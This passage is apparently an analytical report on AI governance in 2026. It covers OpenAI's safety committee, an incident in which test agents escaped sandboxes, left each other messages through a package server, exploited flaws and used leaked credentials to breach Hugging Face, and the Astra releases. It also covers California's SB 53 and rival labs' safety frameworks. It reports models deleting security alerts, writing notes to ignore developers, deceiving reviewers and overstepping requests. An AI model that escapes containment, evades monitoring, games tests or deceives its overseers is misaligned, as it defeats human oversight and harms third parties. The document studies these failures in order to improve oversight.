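The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, says the coalition has asked Bonta to examine the nonprofit's governance and obtain an independent valuation of its assets before the offering. He would have more leverage before the offering than after it, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to settle disputes with a state. He could ask for terms the MOU lacks, such as a duty to report breaches of the safety policy and a rule that no major model goes on sale until the SSC has approved it in writing.

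## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the Astra release decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first large test of the structure OpenAI had agreed with California and Delaware nine months earlier. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) before the break-in. In September OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the highest danger level in its safety policy. The next version did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and OpenAI shelved it later that month.

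### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never planned to release both took part in the break-in. The research model did most of the damage.

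The sandboxes had access to an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents used this server to leave each other messages, and later exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They were trying to cheat on a test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers, found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get in. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and copied four private code repositories. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

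### Where someone could have raised the alarm

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff could have escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Nothing, as far as is known, because nobody had noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team saw agents' messages and some forbidden internet access | Whether to stop the training runs involved |
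| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Whether to stop the test. On-call staff advised that this was not required |
| 4–5 July | The server crashed, and responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it | Whether to suspend all hacking tests until OpenAI understood why |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed on a rebuilt server | Whether the repairs were good enough |
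| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as far as is known |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Whether OpenAI's agents could be responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack. It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Whether to halt other work with the same models |
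| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role and announced that the SSC was overseeing a review | |

By Saturday 27 June, the responders had found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Neither was part of the hacking test the agents were taking, but the on-call staff may have thought that activity resembling hacking was normal during such a test. The agents had gained administrator access the day before, and they kept it for another week.

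The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew about the administrator-level break-in. They had removed a shared credential, blocked the flaws they knew of and rebuilt the server, which suggests they saw the break-in as a security hole to close. The agents found a new hole within about a day. In its account of the restart, OpenAI does not name the person who approved it.

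OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. If so, they could hardly have warned the SSC that agents were working together to escape. But they could still have told it that a model under test had taken over a company server, even without knowing why.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped, because nobody planned to release the research model. The committee also has authority over safety practices in development, which it could have used to keep the tests switched off after 5 July. But to do that it had to know that an internal test had gone wrong, and the Preparedness Framework did not require anyone to tell the committee.

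### What OpenAI said about the committee

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (SSC). It also said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new security controls, which were slowing research. A week later, it promised to review the findings with the SSC and the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson repeating that the SSC was overseeing the review.

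So the committee knew by 21 July, the day after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. It is not known when the committee first heard of the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any role before the breach. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch article reprinted by Ammon News.

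The August report has little more on governance. OpenAI says the investigation and repairs are "subject to review" through its usual safety governance and calls the SSC a source of independent oversight, but it doesn't describe anything the committee asked for or changed. The closest it comes to a finding is admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI said a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents was still under way.

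It is awkward for the SSC to oversee this review, because one obvious question is why the committee itself did not intervene. Either nobody told it, or somebody did and it let the tests continue, and a committee isn't well placed to judge either possibility about itself. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check key findings, and asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. As OpenAI described these assignments, none covered what the directors knew.

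### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI did change its procedures at staff level. In its post of 18 August, it described a new monitoring system that covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The old monitoring had missed these tests because OpenAI had concentrated on work it considered riskier. If the new system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

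The August rule reverses the default that applied in June. On 27 June the responders had a real alarm and let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, they would have had to pause the test after a highest-priority alarm unless they could prove that nothing was wrong. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

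The company is also writing a protocol for what it calls misalignment incidents. The protocol will set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. That last item directly addresses the mistake of 7 July. But none of the four parts OpenAI outlined in August provides for telling the SSC.

On 16 September, OpenAI followed with a disclosure procedure and six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family had written instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers' messages. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.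 An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

The SSC isn't part of this route either, although its members can still find out by reading what OpenAI publishes. Six business days is quick for a public notice but far too slow for a test that is still running. The agents finished their work at Hugging Face only five days after getting back onto the internet.

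### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the breach itself and announced it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The Australian government, by contrast, learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

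Some of the delay may have passed before OpenAI knew. But in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) writes that the company seems not to have told officials for weeks, and treats this as a reason not to trust it with such decisions. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC during those weeks.

The September procedure might not have made much difference. OpenAI generally puts complex cases involving third parties on its slowest track, which, according to Fried and Sabin, has no fixed deadline. There are sensible reasons to delay telling the public, such as giving a victim time to repair a flaw, but they don't justify making the victim wait. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell an affected organisation within a day or two would burden the company very little.

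### Astra reaches the Critical level

On the night of 6 August, while still investigating the breach, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach this level. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

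The research model behind the breach arguably fitted this description already. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But hundreds of agents had worked together and used credentials that people had left exposed, so it's not clear that the model met the definition by itself. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, so it had not given the research model that label. The label would have mattered because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, even if the company never means to release them.

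OpenAI then moved fast:

- **7 August:** It announced its conclusion about Astra, paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent.
- **18 August:** It revealed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that the biggest training run it had planned remained paused.
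- **28 August:** It restarted the largest run, according to Not For Private Gain.
- **1 September:** It declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.
- **3 September:** It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### Did OpenAI follow its own policy?

The framework still did not specify safeguards for the Critical level. *Not For Private Gain* reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to stop further development once it assesses a model as Critical. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It said on 18 August that some training and evaluations had met the new requirements and gone ahead, while many others remained paused.

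OpenAI would probably point out that it had isolated its test environments, tightened the protection of the model's weights and turned on the new monitoring before it made the Critical finding on 1 September. It would probably also point out that the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and that a safeguard can do that even if it wasn't written into the policy beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as something the framework required, which is also how OpenAI saw it.

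The measures were substantial. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing cost of running it. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later, as it had announced two days earlier.

Even so, OpenAI was writing the standard for Astra while deciding whether Astra met it. Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised its safeguards as it needed them, and this is the best argument for setting them in advance. People with a nearly finished product tend to choose precautions that the product can satisfy. Those precautions may also be good, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they were chosen mainly because they were good or because the product could satisfy them.

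Evidence that arrived after the launch raised concerns. Jackson cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The tests were simulations, and the model often appeared to identify them as such. The institute's Robert Kirk was still concerned, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it described as real.

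It is unclear who approved the release. In its posts of 7 and 18 August, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not mention the SAG, the chief executive or the SSC. Under the framework, leadership decides after hearing from the SAG. According to TechCrunch, the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models like Astra. Both accounts can be right if leadership decides and the committee has a veto. That would fit the approval right in OpenAI's agreement with California, but it leaves open whether the committee voted for Astra, raised conditions, or did not object.

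### The model OpenAI shelved

GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI scrapped the release because the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model.

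The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, an awkward time to have nothing new to sell. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful.

OpenAI does not seem to have based the decision on a published rule. The Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for deception, and Jain's "bar" was apparently OpenAI's own standard for alignment. So the company may have held back a model its safety policy would have let it release. That is to its credit, but it also means outsiders can't predict when it will do so again, or notice if it quietly lowers the bar.

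The best evidence suggests that staff stopped the release. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the delay to concerns that the company's researchers had raised and doesn't mention the SSC. Leadership presumably agreed, since the framework gives it the decision. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

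The committee may have had an unreported role in this. Its two earlier requests for delay became public only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit. If it made a third request in September, OpenAI might well describe the result as a company decision.

| Decision | Who is known to have made it | Known role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Let the test continue, 27 June | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required | None |
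| Resume hacking tests, 7 July | Not disclosed | None |
| Slow work on Astra, August | "We", in OpenAI's announcements | Received briefings on security controls after the breach |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Leadership, if OpenAI followed its framework | Had the power to halt it. Any vote is undisclosed |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, by 28 September | Apparently leadership, after researchers raised concerns | None |

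On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. OpenAI wrote that such documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an aspiration. If the company made the documentation compulsory and sent it to the SSC, the committee would for the first time have something to examine before a model was finished.

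*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's fullest later account, came out on 18 November. It describes the safeguards at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and model misbehaviour after release. OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The document has a section on incident response and disclosure, but it is organised around safeguards, not around who has the authority to approve or stop a model.

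### Was the committee bypassed?

The summer's events give critics a strong case. OpenAI had promised two states that a committee with no duty to investors would oversee how it develops models. OpenAI's staff then made several decisions about a model that was breaking out of its confinement, and none of those decisions is known to have gone to the committee. Not For Private Gain describes early warning signs that the nonprofit is not exercising the oversight the agreements were meant to secure, and doubts that a part-time committee with no known staff could exercise it.

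The SSC is better described as "under-informed" than "bypassed". "Bypassed" implies that someone recognised a question for the SSC and kept it from the committee, which the evidence does not show. OpenAI says the people involved did not understand what they were looking at. This is believable, because the company's own response leaders also seem to have missed its significance. But that lack of understanding is a weak excuse for a company that was deliberately testing how well its models could hack.

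The September decision supports the more favourable reading. Researchers were worried about a model, the head of safety systems publicly backed them, and the company gave up a launch at a bad time without any director having to order it. In most companies, that would be a healthy safety process, and a board committee that often had to overrule management would be a sign of trouble. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the decision but objects to leaving such decisions to the company at all, because the next one may cost it more and its competitors may be less careful.

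Both readings are about right, for different kinds of decision. OpenAI's checks worked when there was a release to cancel, but the worst incident came from a model it did not plan to release. A release has a date, a set of test results and people whose job is to say whether the model is ready, so there is a clear point at which to stop. An internal test has none of these. The warnings in June and July appeared as odd activity on a server, and the people who saw them were trying to keep the server running.

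The SSC's powers also mainly concern releases. A modest correction would be to require its approval before OpenAI restarts any test in which a model has taken control of a company system. The SSC could not have reacted within 30 minutes on 27 June, and it shouldn't have to. But on 5 July the tests had already caused a crash, the server was offline, and OpenAI would have lost some research time by waiting a few more days. Kolter, a machine learning professor, could have asked why the agents had sought administrator access.

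## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint under California's SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without protections that the Preparedness Framework required. The group said OpenAI lacked safeguards against the sort of behaviour its agents showed five months later, when they broke into Hugging Face.

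The group also said this violated SB 53, a California law that has required the largest AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. Developers that don't can be fined. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and California has not publicly taken a position.

### The disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

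A table in the Preparedness Framework describes the risk at each capability level in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and one that is also good at hacking might get around the sandboxes and monitoring meant to contain it.

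The safeguards column makes no exception for models that cannot act alone for long. But the risk column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, as requiring the protections for any model rated High. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not.

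The clause covers internal use, although news reports described the alleged breach as a release without safeguards. If OpenAI broke the clause, it did so by letting its staff use the model widely, perhaps before the public could. OpenAI did not argue in the system card that its internal use was too limited for the clause to apply.

### Who had the better reading

OpenAI can point to the heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, and that risk requires a model to have two abilities, then a model with only one of them arguably doesn't need the safeguards.

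A separate rule in the framework makes OpenAI's reading less convincing. OpenAI must write a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That rule already covers a model that is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause adds little. On the Midas Project's reading, the clause covers models that are High in cybersecurity but lack long-range autonomy, and the separate rule covers, for example, an autonomous model that is High only in biology.

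An outside reader had understood the clause the same way long before the dispute. The April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity, but added the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language clear, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's findings.

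The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, though that "probably" suggests the rule really was ambiguous. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. OpenAI instead explained its intended meaning in a document published with the release. It promised to make that meaning more explicit in the framework's next edition, which has not yet been published.

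### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not measure well. The company admitted that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that these results and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), showed that the model lacked it.

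The system card has evidence on both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's own exercises, the model found a key to the system that held security alerts and deleted the alerts its attack had set off. But it failed every challenge when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. The framework's definition is also demanding, since the model must manage a whole attack by itself and trick people if necessary.

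This evidence leaves real doubt about the model's autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it took the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading of the clause.

OpenAI did monitor all of its staff's use of Codex in standard setups, and thought the results suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But it checked the activity only afterwards, and conceded that this could not prevent harm well enough to support a safeguards report for internal use. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, that concession would be strong evidence against the company.

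### What California did

Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the complaint. A representative said the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the office had not announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The California Attorney General's office did pursue OpenAI over later cybersecurity incidents, issuing a subpoena in September and suing in November. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the subpoena, he said the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that he said on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

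The silence about GPT-5.3-Codex is weak evidence about whether the complaint has merit. Prosecutors often prefer a case with a victim, and a dispute over two columns of a table would be an awkward first test of a new law. Still, every developer would have learned from a ruling whether it could rely on its own interpretation after a release. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

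### What SB 53 adds to internal escalation

The act applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, manages internal use and makes sure staff carry this out.

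The last requirement brings internal governance into the law, but the act doesn't prescribe a structure. A company could leave every decision to its chief executive, provided it described that arrangement and followed it. Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. They can also change them, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The act gives some employees an anonymous way to report concerns:

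- **Who can use it:** Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer in another team might not qualify.
- **What they can report:** A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They must believe in good faith that the information shows one or the other.
- **What they hear back:** A monthly update on the investigation and the company's response.
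- **Who else hears:** The company's officers and directors, at least once a quarter. The company need not share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

These employees may also report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate against them. If a worker shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the worker anyway. A worker who wins can recover legal fees.

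Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher had reported on 20 January 2026 that colleagues were widely using GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. OpenAI released the model on 5 February, but the first update would not have been due until around 20 February, and the directors might not have seen the report until the end of March. Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is not a director of the for-profit, so he would have had to rely on his separate right to the safety information its directors receive.

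Anthropic's board also receives quarterly notice of reports made through the company's own channel, but SB 53 makes this a legal duty and adds the monthly reply. These requirements make it harder for a company to ignore a complaint, but an employee in a hurry would do better to call the attorney general.

### Penalties and exceptions

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of the framework rules, and a court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Penalties apply to failing to publish a framework, follow it or report an incident, and to making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence doesn't apply to the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would therefore help it much more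 against a charge of misleading the public than against a charge of breaking its framework.

The maximum penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation at the time, which makes it like a $1 fine for someone with $730,000. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies need only choose a safety plan, be honest about it, and either follow it or change it. Embarrassment may well be a greater deterrent than the penalty. If a court found that OpenAI had broken its safety framework, that could also help people suing the company over a later accident.

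Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the office a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

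The Hugging Face breach did not trigger the 15-day rule, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most incidents the act covers involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not in a test meant to elicit that behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's test as excluded, which is debatable because the company was testing the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to escape its controls.

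In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to act on it. The Midas Project had wanted something similar in February, when it sought better protection against models that misbehave inside the company.

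### The second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* and identified it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the clause but did not dispute that the Preparedness Framework was binding. The May document makes it much harder to argue that the Preparedness Framework is legally binding for later events.

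| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Almost the same definition, but no rule to halt development |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use of models at the High level in cybersecurity | Applies "in some cases", to the risk that a model evades oversight |
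| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on tests | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Changes | The SAG advises and leadership decides | The legal department runs the process, and the SSC sees material changes |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. It is weaker on the points most relevant to the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. But it covers much smaller disasters and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks, although OpenAI describes most of its work on those two risks as exploratory. The newer document also guarantees that the SSC will see material changes, which the Preparedness Framework does not, but it doesn't give the committee a vote on them.

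Calvin and Johnston both told Fortune (2026) that the model involved in the July breach appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. If they were right, continuing to develop it would have departed from the safety policy but probably not violated SB 53, because the separate Frontier Governance Framework has no rule to halt development. Before May, the attorney general could have argued that each such departure carried a penalty of up to $1 million.

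Departing from the Preparedness Framework can still have legal consequences. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had followed the framework, the attorney general could allege a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, or deception under older consumer law. He also has powers over the nonprofit under the California MOU. But all of these require more than the departure itself, and if OpenAI honestly announced that it had set a rule aside, that would remove much of the case for deception.

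OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping two documents. It wants one to be a single public account of how it meets the baseline requirements of different laws, including California's and the EU's. It uses the other, the Preparedness Framework, to develop the science of managing severe risks and to record practices that go beyond the law. The Preparedness Framework also has its own definition of catastrophe and applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model.

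There is a reasonable case for keeping the legal document separate from the safety policy. If regulators could fine a company for breaking any commitment in an ambitious policy, its lawyers would have good reason to remove the ambitious ones. A separate legal document lets safety staff try out stricter rules without making each one a legal liability. But it also lets OpenAI gain the public's trust with the strict document while answering to the state mainly for the looser one.

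Anthropic had taken the same approach before OpenAI. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher objects that this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An outside auditor would not solve this, because a company can easily pass an audit against weak rules. Gallagher would rather have an expert body write the standards, as one does for US company accounts. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball takes the opposing view that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set the best standards now.

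### Oversight duties in the EU and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who should oversee risk. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they should assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and for checking that these arrangements work. A board committee can do the overseeing. The executive in charge of monitoring should not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. Companies must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and remind workers every year of the whistleblower protection policy.

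OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited. They are responsible for the models it provides in Europe, but they probably could not stop a test in San Francisco. The SSC would be better able to stop one.

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

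As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act, as amended, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and they will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee compliance.

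OpenAI supports both states' laws and sees them, along with one in Illinois, as steps toward a common national baseline, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). But the RAISE Act has no anonymous channel like California's, so it does not guarantee that a staff warning will reach a developer's directors.

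## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: who decides when a threshold is crossed

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, have no body outside ordinary management that can even question a release. Meta's safety policy leaves the main decisions to two executives, identified by job title. Google DeepMind and xAI do not identify their decision-makers. None of the three policies requires anyone to ask the parent company's board before releasing a dangerous model.

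| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has reached a threshold | Not specified | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not specified |
| Who approves release | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, though one passage also lets the director approve | Not specified |
| Who must hear of a suspected breach | Not specified, but unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review a yearly check | An internal governance team and the same two executives, under a protocol still in development | Not specified |
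| Role of the parent company's board | None stated | Oversees "product and regulatory compliance" | None stated |

### Google DeepMind's unnamed governance function

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels as an early warning.

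If a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. The plan will usually involve more safeguards, but if the company thinks the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Doing so could sensibly correct a badly set threshold, but it could also be a way to avoid responding to a valid warning. The policy does not assign this decision to anyone in particular.

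If the model has reached the critical level, Google DeepMind can release it only after "the appropriate governance function" reviews a safety case and finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google. This is a strength, since OpenAI's policy has no comparable checkpoint for internal use. But further development does not need this clearance, so a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach might not either.

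The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. All three are part of management, under the authority of Alphabet's board. Version 3.1 does not mention them, though they may still do the same work. An outsider can't tell whether safety researchers or product executives accept the risk of a release.

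Alphabet's directors could overrule any of these councils, but the policy does not require anyone to tell them about a disputed release. They might see Google DeepMind's yearly review of whether it has followed the framework. The company must review its compliance sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that compliance has been "materially undermined". The results go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which could include Alphabet's board or be a committee of managers.

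Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim does not cover breaches of the company's rules that create no such risk, for example if staff skip a required review of a model that turns out to be safe.

The governance section of Google DeepMind's framework is three sentences long. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that approves of the update overall, describes the section as "thin" and external accountability as limited. The company may well have detailed procedures that it hasn't published. But it also gives its decision-makers a lot of discretion, especially when competitors are careless. When they judge the remaining risk of misuse, they may consider that another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections. Google DeepMind can use this argument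 in an ordinary review, without a public announcement or the extra votes that Anthropic requires.

### Meta's two executives

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is much clearer about who decides. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model to one of three risk levels, based on what it could do without safeguards. A "high" model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe if Meta deployed it. A "critical" model could do so while Meta was still developing it, or could make possible a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent under its deployment plans. Meta promises to release a model at either level only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

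The rules for approving a release are less consistent. One passage lets the Chief AI Officer "or" the director approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the director wanted to delay a release for more tests and the Chief AI Officer did not, the Chief AI Officer would presumably win, because the director reports to that officer.

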